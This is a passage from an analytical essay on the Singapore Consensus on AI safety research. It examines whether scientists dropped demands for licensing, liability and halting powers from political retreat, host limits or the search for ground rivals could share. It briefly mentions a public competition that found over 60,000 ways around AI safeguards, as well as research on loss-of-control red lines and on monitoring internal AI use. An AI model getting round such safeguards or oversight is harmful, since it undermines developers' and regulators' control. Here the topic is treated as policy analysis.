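Of the missing demands, licensing and halting would give a government power over whether a system exists at all, and liability would make a company pay for the harm it causes. Companies would probably resist these demands most. They are also hard to restate as technical problems, since the main questions about a licensing law are legal and political. Whistleblower protection is hard to restate for the same reason, though it threatens companies' business much less. The omissions therefore fit the scope clause as well as they fit the idea that the drafters avoided confrontation.

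The Singapore Consensus does include research on technology that a government could use to enforce rules on AI. It calls for work on chips that can block or stop a computing job if it fails an authentication check. A country with a licensing law could set these chips to reject any large training run without a licence. The Consensus says such hardware could enforce requirements about who may run what, and could help verify that countries are keeping to international agreements. It doesn't say what the requirements or agreements should be, though the research would be less useful without them. It also says that tools for explaining a model's decisions can help people work out who is accountable when a system fails. A court could use the results, but the Consensus doesn't call for a liability law.

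Put most simply, the Singapore committee kept and greatly expanded the research half of the *Science* paper and dropped the half about governance. Much of the Singapore text continues the earlier paper's own research agenda, for instance on tests for dangerous capabilities. Its passage on audit infrastructure cites specialist papers on auditing, not the *Science* paper, and could have been written without reworking that paper's demand for audits. The table should therefore not be read as a record of demands that the committee turned into research.

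### The July 2026 edition

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, brought together more than a hundred participants from thirteen countries. All eight members of the 2025 committee stayed on, and six people joined them: Andrew Yao, Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI, Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. Seven of the fourteen members had co-written the *Science* paper, compared with six of the eight in 2025. Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed for the first time.

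The 2026 edition still excludes policy research, but in several places it is blunter about companies, and closer to a governance demand, than the 2025 edition. This is despite the addition to the committee of an official and an industry representative, which might have been expected to make the text more cautious.

They attribute the changes mainly to what had happened since. People were using AI for cyberattacks and to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and chatbots had reinforced harmful beliefs in some vulnerable users. By common benchmarks, open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so dangerous abilities could soon spread in models that nobody could recall. Closed models were also easy to misuse. In one large public competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 systems.

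Societies have to withstand whatever harm developers can't prevent, so Bengio and colleagues made *societal resilience* a fourth area of research. In 2025 the topic had a single paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. The new chapter covers faster repair of software weaknesses, shared incident reporting, preparation for biological and chemical attacks, and the public's ability to recognise scams and fake content. It also has a section on institutions for AI agents, such as systems that would give each agent an identity and a reputation.

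The monitoring of models and chips also moved into this chapter and now includes something closer to registration. AI companies often use their most capable models internally before release, and by 2026 they were using them to help build and check the next ones. Outsiders can see little of this. The 2026 edition proposes research on secure infrastructure that would keep "external authorities" aware of internal uses of AI systems above certain regulatory thresholds. Building this infrastructure is still a research problem, but public authorities would be the ones using it, and it presupposes that some regulation is in force.

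The 2026 drafters report a firm academic consensus that deeper access allows better audits. They now see a gap between the secure audits that are possible and those that companies and auditors carry out. Auditors also rarely examine how a company is run, although its response to a warning may matter as much as the warning itself. These complaints are about practice, and although more research could make audits cheaper or safer, it can't make a company accept one.

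The Singapore Consensus similarly complains that some companies have revised their safety frameworks when their systems crossed the risk thresholds in them, or when regulations took effect. It doesn't name the companies or say whether the revisions were justified, and a company may have good reasons to change a threshold that it set badly. But an if-then commitment does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it once the condition is met. The revisions look like evidence for the view in the *Science* paper that such commitments could only be a stopgap.

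#### Two additions for people outside research

Bengio and colleagues have translated the research agenda into a new note for policymakers. It has seven headings: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. Under each, they say what is at stake and list the most urgent research. They intend the note to inform research funding, technical standards and international coordination, and don't mention legislation as a purpose.

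In some fields, the note suggests that research is the smaller part of the problem. On sexual images of children, for example, it calls the science "comparatively mature". The obstacles are that developers haven't agreed on standards or adopted the tools, and that users can easily remove some of the safeguards. Better science would help with the safeguards, but someone would still have to persuade or compel developers to use what already exists, and the note doesn't say who should do this.

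Other items come close to policy proposals. To make biological weapons harder to obtain, the drafters want commercial orders for synthetic DNA to be screened worldwide. Researchers can design the screening software, but companies in many countries would have to use it, and some would presumably do so only if a law required it. For loss of control, the note calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines", meaning lines precise enough to check. As in 2025, researchers are to draw the lines.

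The companion report on AI agents instead sets out ten principles for managing the risks of systems that act on their own, and advises the people who build and run them. One principle is *least privilege*, which means an agent should have only the access it needs for its current task. For example, an assistant booking a flight may need a calendar and a payment card, but it does not need its user's medical records, and it should lose access to the card once it has paid.

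On least privilege, the companion report says that agent developers should limit an agent's permissions to the task, businesses that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud companies should provide isolated places for agents to run. The report also compares guidance from Singapore, China and the United States, and notes that least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation". It describes its findings as exploratory.

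These principles tell companies what they should do, which the main report mostly avoids, but don't ask governments to make them do it. They are therefore neither a research priority nor a governance demand. They resemble the voluntary codes that Russell told the University of Oxford were no substitute for strict regulation, although they come from a group of scientists, officials and companies rather than from industry alone, and a regulator could later turn them into rules.

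#### What the 2026 drafters say about policy

The clearest change in the new edition is in the executive summary, where Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. They argue that better methods are therefore not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to make developers adopt the best practices. The 2025 text had said only that technical solutions were insufficient.

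In its conclusion, the Singapore Consensus doubts that a lack of scientific progress is even the main obstacle to managing AI risk. It says researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the danger, but market incentives had not been enough to make companies act. It argues that technical solutions "need to be complemented with robust policies", and warns against treating AI as a race between great powers, because competitors may cut corners on safety.

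These statements make it less likely that the Singapore Consensus reflected a shift toward seeing research as a replacement for regulation. By July 2026, at least, the committee was saying the opposite. Its statements then may not reflect its views in April 2025, because the committee had grown and the incidents of the intervening year had given it new reasons to worry. But the earlier text already made a milder version of the same point, and most of the people who led the work were the same.

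The statements still fall short of the demands of 2024. "Accountability mechanisms" could mean liability for harm, mandatory audits or only public reporting, which would place very different burdens on a company. Someone who favours light regulation and someone who favours strict licensing could both support "robust policies". The executive summary, the note for policymakers and the conclusion don't mention licensing or a power to halt development.

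The one fairly specific request to governments is in the last paragraph of the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues write that scientists need help from policymakers too, who could set up ways for frontier developers to disclose and report more. This sounds like a modest form of the registration and incident reporting in the *Science* paper, although the 2026 edition doesn't say whether it should be voluntary. In the 2024 paper, the information was for regulators who could act on it, whereas the 2026 edition presents it as a help to research.

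## The case that scientists retreated under political pressure

When *Science* published the consensus paper on the eve of the Seoul summit in May 2024, its authors had some reason to hope that governments would act. By April 2025, when six of them were leading the work in Singapore, the governor of California had vetoed an AI safety bill that three of the paper's twenty-five authors had publicly supported. A new American president had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and his vice-president had told a summit in Paris that he wasn't there to talk about safety. The scientists had asked for safety cases and a power to halt development in 2024, and perhaps they left governance demands out of the Singapore document because governments had stopped listening.

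This argument is a reconstruction from public events and the wording of the Singapore Consensus, and doesn't come from a particular critic. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, comes fairly close, but it blames governments, which "simply won't listen" to the experts. Someone who agrees might then suspect that the experts eventually asked for less, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

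### The political setbacks

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. On 7 August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders in support of the bill, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). A week later Bengio (2024) replied in Fortune to the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, defending the bill as a "light touch" first step. That September Hinton also signed a statement of support by employees of leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*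 (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing. He wanted any such law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

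A scientist who hoped to get a better bill past the same governor would naturally respond by producing the evidence. The veto could therefore have pushed scientists towards research without changing their minds about regulation.

The next setback came from the federal government on 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. President Joe Biden had issued the order in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, and was the closest thing the United States had to registration. The four professors had called it a good start. Trump revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and gave no reason specific to AI.

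Three weeks later, leaders met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and used it to promote investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussion of risk as "excised" from the programme. Organisations that wanted to present their work on security threats or company safety frameworks had to hire rooms in hotels around the city. The organisers assigned a back room to the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had just delivered to the governments that commissioned it.

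On 11 February the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity". He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future (*Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, Spectator) and warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Associated Press, 2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement, but the United States and Britain did not. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) suggests that the two countries objected to an empty text, not to AI safety. This is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech, though it may be true of Britain.

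On 14 February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. This excluded one subject on the *Science* paper's research agenda, reducing bias. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later a British minister cited Bengio's report in a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The minister warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The scientists had been trying to get governments to say this for two years, so the new name is weak evidence that Britain had turned against them.

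The evidence from the European Union is weaker still. The proposed AI liability directive would have made it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI, and the *Science* paper had asked for liability too. The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), an annex to its plans for the year, listed the directive among proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw within six months. The Commission published the plans on the day of Vance's speech, but it must have drawn up a list of that length well before he spoke. Its stated reason, that it foresaw no agreement, was also the one it gave for withdrawing a 2008 proposal for a directive on equal treatment. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the directive's prospects were already poor before the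 summit.

The veto, the revocation and the Paris summit are enough to support the argument. In just over four months, the scientists lost a law they had campaigned for, the main American reporting requirement, and the summit series through which they had hoped to reach heads of government.

### The wording of the Singapore Consensus

Parts of the Singapore Consensus would have suited the mood in Paris. Its introduction says that a trusted AI ecosystem helps people to embrace AI and "gives maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". Read alone, this passage might suggest that the purpose of safety research is to make the public more willing to use AI. The British press release on the renamed institute similarly argues that public confidence leads to wider use of AI and then to economic growth.

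Two of the five writing coordinators of the Singapore Consensus, Vanessa Wilfred and Lee Wan Sie, worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency whose job includes promoting the country's digital economy. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's website, officials of the authority write that safe design gives people the confidence to "embrace and adopt" AI innovations. The Singapore Consensus has almost the same sentence. The officials may have supplied this language or copied it from the finished document.

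But scientists had connected safety with commercial success before any of the setbacks. In August 2024, while arguing for SB 1047, Bengio and colleagues told California's leaders that the bill's safety checks would strengthen the public confidence that AI companies need to succeed. So a friendly remark about innovation doesn't show that its author has given up on regulation. The author may only be trying to persuade people who care about innovation.

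In context, the word "backlash" most naturally means a public reaction against AI after something goes wrong. A critic could read it as a sign that the drafters feared offending Washington, but nothing else in the passage supports that reading.

The absence of governance demands from the Singapore Consensus is still the best textual evidence for a retreat, but it is not very strong. Research agendas rarely contain such demands, so a meeting on research would probably produce a document without them whether or not the scientists had retreated. Suppose the probability of such a document is 95% if they had retreated and 85% if they hadn't. A reader who initially thought a retreat was as likely as not should then raise her estimate only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar result.

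### Which came first

Putting the political events and the scientists' documents in one sequence gives a better test.

| Date | Governments | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Nations at Bletchley commission an evidence report | |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | *Science* paper, with governance demands |
| August 2024 | | Letter in support of SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | | IDAIS statement in Venice |
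| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the US election | |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI | |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris; European Commission lists the liability directive for withdrawal | |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | |
| 26 April 2025 | | Singapore meeting |
| 8 May 2025 | | Singapore Consensus |

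The Singapore Consensus came after all the setbacks, as the retreat argument requires. Two of the works it cites date from April 2025, so the committee can't have finished its draft much before the meeting. The drafters therefore knew about the veto, the revocation and Paris while they were still writing, and had time to take them into account.

But the idea of keeping policy out of a scientific document is older than the setbacks. The governments at Bletchley asked for a report on the evidence, without policy recommendations, and Bengio agreed to lead it while he was still publicly asking for regulation. In Venice in September 2024, before the veto and two months before the election, the scientists of the International Dialogues called for AI safety to be an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from the rivalry between states. The technical meeting of Chinese and Western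 scientists in Singapore was more or less what they had proposed.

These precedents refute a simple version of the retreat argument, in which Trump's election gave scientists the idea of confining themselves to research. The broader argument could still be right, since the scientists could have known about the format for years and chosen it in 2025 because the alternatives looked hopeless.

The *Science* paper proposed that governments assess developers' safety cases and prepare to license the most dangerous future systems. Less than three months later, two of its best-known authors, together with Russell, recommended SB 1047 in a letter, partly because the bill had no licensing regime and let companies assess their own risks without needing an agency's permission to train or release a model. The bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

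If asking for less is a retreat, the retreat began before the veto. Scientists faced considerable political pressure in August 2024, but it came from other sources. The professors complained about investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction and about a gridlocked Congress that had left regulation to the states. OpenAI also opposed the bill.

I would be a mistake to read too much into this, however.

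Legislators wrote the bill, so the professors could only support or oppose it. They described it as a first step, and they may still have wanted a licensing law while preferring a weak bill to none.

The planning committee's geography is another problem for the retreat argument. Three of its eight members worked in the United States, two in Montreal, two in Beijing and one in Singapore. The setbacks happened in America and Europe, and it isn't obvious why they would have led Xue Lan or Zhang Ya-Qin to lower his demands. A supporter of the argument could reply that a consensus document needs everyone's agreement, so a few discouraged members would be enough to weaken it.

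### Three meanings of "retreat"

The evidence for a retreat depends on whether the term means that the scientists changed their minds about regulation, still wanted it but thought it hopeless to ask, or accepted limits set by their host.

#### They changed their minds

Little evidence supports the claim that scientists retreated under political pressure. In 2025 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Hadfield, who all co-wrote the *Science* paper, signed a letter supporting SB 813, another California bill on AI safety standards. The letter, *The Merits of SB 813*, was public by May, around the time of the Singapore Consensus. They would probably not have endorsed another bill after the veto if they had lost faith in legislation.

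They did choose cautious words, praising SB 813 as a "pragmatic approach" that would preserve innovation. They may have learned from the veto what California's politicians wanted to hear. But they had already called SB 1047 light-touch in 2024, so their tone changed little.

Max Tegmark, a planning committee member and writing coordinator for the Singapore Consensus, wanted firmer rules even on the day it was published. He told Davies he hoped governments would soon treat AI like other powerful industries such as biotechnology, where countries have safety standards and new drugs must pass trials. Requiring a product to pass a trial before it can be sold is close to licensing. Tegmark did not co-author the *Science* paper, so his view doesn't settle what the people who wrote it thought.

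#### They thought it was hopeless to ask

The best evidence of motive comes from another interview that Tegmark gave at the time, to the news agency AFP. In The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025), he says that the mood in Singapore was "exactly the opposite of Paris" and that many participants told him they had "got their mojo back". AFP reports that the Paris summit had disappointed many safety researchers and that observers expected the next summit, in India, to be much like it. Anyone who wanted to ask governments for binding rules in the spring of 2025 had good reason to expect a refusal.

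Tegmark also gave a reason to do research in these circumstances: "The easiest way to get the political will is to do the nerd research." His example was nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun and cause worldwide famine. He argued that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev took the danger seriously and agreed to restrain their arsenals without anyone having to live through a nuclear winter.

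The two leaders had many other reasons to reach an agreement, so the example is weaker evidence than Tegmark suggests, but it does show his reasoning. He believed that governments lacked the will to regulate AI and that research could help create it. He told AFP that experts' work could influence policy towards enforcing safety on developers. He changed tactics but still wants rules, so "retreat" is a fair word only if it means giving up one way of pursuing them to try another.

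Even this may overstate how discouraged Tegmark was. He told Davies that Paris had left a "misimpression" that people disagree about AI safety, and that he now felt much more optimistic about the next summit. As an organiser, he had good reason to sound positive about his own event. Bengio was more restrained, telling AFP only that there was "global convergence around the technical challenges in AI safety".

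The SB 813 letter is also evidence that the scientists had not lost hope in general. Some of the same scientists were still asking for legislation where they saw a chance of getting it, in a state whose governor had said he would accept the right bill. They may have judged the prospects separately in each place and concluded that an international meeting two months after Paris was a poor place for demands.

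#### The host set the limits

The Infocomm Media Development Authority organised the Singapore meeting with support from the country's digital ministry. The Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025* gives its purpose as advancing "technically and scientifically grounded conversations" on AI safety. If the invitation stated that purpose, the scientists discussed research as they had been invited to, and didn't have to give up any governance demands to do so.

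The meeting's timing also has an ordinary explanation. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025), the digital minister noted that some 8,500 people were in Singapore for an international research conference. Their presence made it convenient to hold a one-day meeting on safety research. She also mentioned that Singapore would hold a general election in seven days. Nothing in her remarks suggests that the election affected the programme, though a government might prefer to avoid an argument with Washington or Beijing over AI regulation during a campaign.

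Singapore, the host, was open to AI governance. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the authority's officials describe it as a separate task that the country pursues with its neighbours, mainly through voluntary guides for companies. They also hoped the Singapore Consensus would help countries coordinate their research and regulation. The organisers planned to present the consensus to digital ministers later in May, according to MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025). At a government roundtable described in MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, technical experts took officials through the three research areas. The scientists were still advising governments, and the advice was about research.

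But the host and the scientists were not entirely separate. AFP calls Tegmark a conference organiser, and the eight members of the planning committee, none of them an official, wrote the first draft. They could presumably have argued for a section on governance. Politics may also have influenced the host, since a host who wants to demonstrate agreement will choose a subject on which people agree. Tegmark thought the Singapore government had been "clever" to show that there was agreement on AI safety after all, which suggests he saw the meeting as an answer to Paris.

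#### The missing evidence

Of the three explanations, the host's limits explain the most with the fewest assumptions. Tegmark's remarks give some support to the idea that scientists saw little point in making demands at the time, but they are one man's view, and he doesn't say in either interview why the document excludes policy research. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* reports that the drafters left political questions out intentionally. That is already clear from the scope clause, and it doesn't explain why they did so.

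The invitation and the early drafts would be far more informative. If the organisers had already limited the meeting to technical research before November 2024, Trump's election can't have been the reason. If a January 2025 draft had a chapter on licensing that the committee deleted after Paris, that would be very strong evidence of a retreat. It would also help to know whether any participant asked for governance demands during the consultation, and how the committee replied.

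## The case that scientists looked for ground rivals could share

The scientists may have written a research agenda because rivals could agree on one, rather than because they were discouraged. Many of the people in Singapore worked for competing companies or in competing countries. To get a text that all of them would accept, the organisers needed a subject on which they could agree without giving up much, and safety research seemed to be one.

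Unlike the argument about retreat, supporters made this argument explicitly at the time. In the Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues call such subjects *areas of mutual interest*, meaning research and information that AI developers would want to share widely out of self-interest.

### Why a competitor would share

Boeing and Airbus compete for customers, but, as Song and colleagues point out, they work together on safety information and standards. A passenger who hears about a crash may become afraid of flying, whoever made the plane, so each manufacturer has a reason to help prevent the other's planes from crashing. Song and colleagues think AI is similar, because no company or country benefits when an accident happens or a model helps a criminal. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added that a few well-publicised incidents in one place can make people uneasy about the technology worldwide.

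On this view, a company should share a piece of safety work if it expects to gain more from fewer accidents than it loses in competitive advantage. Suppose a company invents a test that would lower the chance of a serious accident at a rival by one percentage point a year. Such an accident would cost the inventor $5 billion in lost customers, so sharing the test is worth $50 million a year to it. If the test gives the rival an advantage worth $10 million, the inventor should share it. If the rival could also use the test to build a much better model, at a cost to the inventor of $200 million in sales, the inventor should keep it secret. (All these figures are invented.)

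Max Tegmark, of the planning committee, told Davies that companies had sent people to Singapore because they wanted to share their safety concerns, and that "they don't have to share their secret sauce" to do so. He thought governments had a similar interest, since none of them wants a nuclear disaster in a rival country.

The comparison with aviation helps the argument less than it seems to. Aviation authorities have to approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers, so Boeing and Airbus already share safety information under something close to licensing. Their example shows that competitors can cooperate on safety, but not that they would without a regulator.

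### The four risks of working with a rival

Song and colleagues base their claim that AI has such areas on a paper published in the month of the meeting. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined what could go wrong when hostile countries work together on AI safety. At least five of the paper's 22 authors, including Bengio and Sören Mindermann, also contributed to the Singapore text, so the paper isn't independent support for it.

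Bucknall and colleagues first describe why rivals have cooperated on sensitive technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. The Open Skies Treaty reduced uncertainty by letting its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. The United States and Russia pooled money and expertise for the International Space Station.

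The paper then names four risks:

- The joint work may make AI systems in general more capable. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can make the chatbots both safer and more useful. A country that hoped to be the only one with a more capable system wouldn't want to help others in this way.
- The rival may gain more than its partner does, and so catch up.
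- The work may expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- A dishonest partner may do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides will use.

Bucknall and colleagues rate four research areas against these risks. They chose areas where international cooperation had already begun or had prominent advocates.

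| Area | Makes AI in general more capable | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems, chips or data centres) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (shared standards and best practices) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
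| Evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safe it is) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* concludes that verification and protocols may be well suited to cooperation between rivals, and that infrastructure and evaluations are harder. It rates no area's risks above moderate and says that rivals needn't avoid the harder two.

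These ratings are the authors' judgements, supported by examples but no measurements. They cover only part of the Singapore agenda. For instance, the paper doesn't rate research on safer training methods, which takes up much of the agenda's chapter on development and which companies might well want to keep private. The paper also considers only the risks of cooperating in each area and leaves the benefits to future work.

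Song and colleagues cite Bucknall and colleagues for the view that certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations are promising areas for cooperation. This slightly overstates the finding, because Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the harder areas. The sentence is not wrong, since "certain" limits the claim to some evaluations. Rivals could build a test for false or biased answers together without revealing any secrets, but building a test for skill at making weapons might reveal some.

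### A meter and a hacking test

Suppose the United States and China agree that each will tell the other before it lets a company train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. Each needs a way to check that the other is complying, so their researchers jointly design a meter for data centres that reports only whether a training run has passed the limit.

This project does well on the first two risks. Knowing how much computing power a rival used doesn't help anyone build a better model, and the meter reveals only what both sides have agreed to disclose. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limits planes to certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

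The other two risks need more care. An inspector installing the meter could see what security the data centre has, and one side could build in a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Rivals could therefore work on the meter together at acceptable risk, provided their researchers can design it without knowing the details of each other's chips. Some researchers proposing this kind of hardware say their designs meet that condition, but the field is young.

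If the same researchers wanted to measure how well the best models can attack computer networks, they would have to share their methods for getting the strongest performance out of a model, and those methods can also improve products. For example, researchers found that a model did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built this instruction into their systems. The country with the weaker models would probably learn more from the exchange. A realistic test might also require details of the networks that each country most wants to protect, and a joint test would give foreign researchers access to an unreleased model.

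Such a project fails, at least between the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations less harshly, because their rating also covers harmless kinds. Song and colleagues think it may be in a country's interest to warn others that a new system could help criminals around the world, but they say that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share".

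### A licensing regime in the same room

The people in Singapore attended as individuals and had no authority to bind anyone, so they couldn't have set up a licensing regime. At most, they could have asked governments to set one up. The *Science* paper had asked governments to prepare to do so.

The four risks don't explain why the scientists didn't ask for licensing. People can discuss who should need a licence without revealing how to build a model or where a country's networks are weak. Bucknall and colleagues give protocols, which they define to include binding ones, the lowest risk ratings of all. By their criteria, a proposal for licensing would be safer to discuss than most of the research in the Singapore Consensus. However, they warn that protocols can be more political than research, and that states and companies have used standard-setting to advance their own interests.

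The idea of mutual interest is more useful here, because a licensing regime would help some competitors and hurt others. Suppose one company is ready to train its next model in March and its rival won't be ready until September. If a new authority needs six months to issue its first licences, the leader loses its whole advantage, while the rival isn't delayed. Employees at both companies might think licensing wise, but they would have very different reasons to worry about their employers' reaction. Similarly, a country that licenses its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't. By contrast, a study of how to run a secure audit barely changes anyone's competitive position.

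Rivals do sometimes agree on limits. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a restriction and had nothing to do with research, but neither country seems to have given up anything it wanted. Rivals may therefore judge an agreement by how much they must give up, and a governance demand that requires little of them could be as acceptable as a research priority.

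If so, the search for common ground explains why the Singapore Consensus omits licensing much better than it explains why milder demands are missing. The clearest example is incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues include standards for incident reports among the protocols that suit rivals, and officials discussed incident reporting as a practical next step at the roundtable that MDDI describes. A sentence asking governments to require reports of serious incidents might well have survived the consultation in Singapore. The decision to write about technical research is a simpler explanation for its absence.

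### Singapore's position

Singapore had working relations with both leading AI powers. In her opening remarks in April 2025, Teo said her government had worked with partners such as the United States to align approaches to governing AI. She also said AI safety had been a focus of its digital policy talks with China the year before. Davies quotes Xue Lan, of the planning committee, as calling the document a promising sign of shared commitment "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation".

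The host also had its own interests. Teo admitted that Singapore might not design the most advanced chips or models, and said that citizens feel the effects of AI without much say over its direction. A year later, in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she worried that countries were coming to depend on systems that they neither control nor can fully inspect. She also wanted Singapore to attract AI researchers and companies by being a place that people trust. A small country like this benefits when the large ones discuss safety, especially on its territory, but has little to gain from telling either of them what to forbid.

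The host still wanted policy as well as research. Teo told the scientists in 2025 that they would discuss how to turn safety research into "real, effective policy", and she hoped the meeting would be a bridge to policy discussions.

The 2025 contributors included employees of competing American companies and researchers from Chinese universities and institutes, but nobody from a Chinese ministry, China's largest technology companies or the American federal government. The document is therefore good evidence that people from rival American companies could agree on research priorities, and that scientists from the two countries could too, but it is not evidence that the two governments agreed on anything.

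### Why organisers may prefer technical subjects

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises people who organise unofficial meetings on AI safety between Americans, Chinese and others. It recommends meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. It is unclear whether the Singapore organisers used this advice, but Heide contributed to the 2025 Consensus.

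The guidance draws heavily on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control from 1957 onwards. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to put technical discussions on the agenda, because technical problems more often have a right answer that people can look for together, while political disagreements tend to be harder to settle. They also expect people who have worked on a technical problem together to have better conversations about policy later.

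Keeping to technical subjects may also protect the participants, because officials may suspect scientists who talk to a rival country's experts of trying to make foreign policy without permission. Some scientists who took part in Pugwash lost influence at home, and President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided the group because it feared accusations of dealing with communist stooges. In the spring of 2025, an American would have been easy to attack for joining Chinese scientists in asking Washington to restrain American companies, but could much more easily have defended a paper about measuring risk.

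But Guest and colleagues worry that safety experts in technical discussions will accidentally reveal how to build more capable systems, a risk that is mostly absent from policy discussions. They advise organisers to discourage technical details and focus on conceptual questions. A list of research priorities fits this advice fairly well, because it names unsolved problems and so reveals few solutions.

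The guidance only partly supports leaving governance out. Guest and colleagues say that policy discussions are important too and that organisers should think carefully about the balance. They suggest that a public statement after the meeting could recommend particular policies. Their list of subjects for a meeting between Americans and Chinese includes licensing the most advanced training runs, testing models before release and tracking large computing clusters. They evidently thought participants could discuss these subjects, though they don't assume that participants will agree on them.

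### Whether the agreement was too easy

A sceptic could say that people agreed in Singapore because the agreement didn't oblige them to do anything. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish *coordination*, in which parties recognise shared views or pursue common goals separately, from *collaboration*, in which they do the work together. The Singapore Consensus is coordination. An employee of OpenAI and one of Google DeepMind could both support it without taking on new duties.

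A supporter could reply that even an agreement that is easy to sign is informative. Guest and colleagues argue that if experts in each country see that experts in the other take the danger seriously, it is harder for either side to justify skipping precautions by saying the other will skip them too. Technical work has also helped rivals reach binding agreements. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, and Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping arms control. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because the two governments themselves took part.

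Another worry is that talks about research displace harder talks. Officials and scientists have limited time, and a government that doesn't want to regulate can point to its support for research as proof that it is doing something. There is little sign of this displacement among the scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety issued further recommendations in July 2025 and April 2026, so they were still willing to make demands after the Singapore meeting. It is much harder to find out whether any government has used the Consensus as an excuse not to regulate, because a government would rarely say so.

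Those other statements are a bigger problem for the argument. Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on the Beijing red lines more than a year before the Singapore meeting. Three founders of that series, Bengio, Russell and Zhang, were on the Singapore planning committee. They knew from experience that the rivalry between China and the West didn't prevent scientists from making governance demands together.

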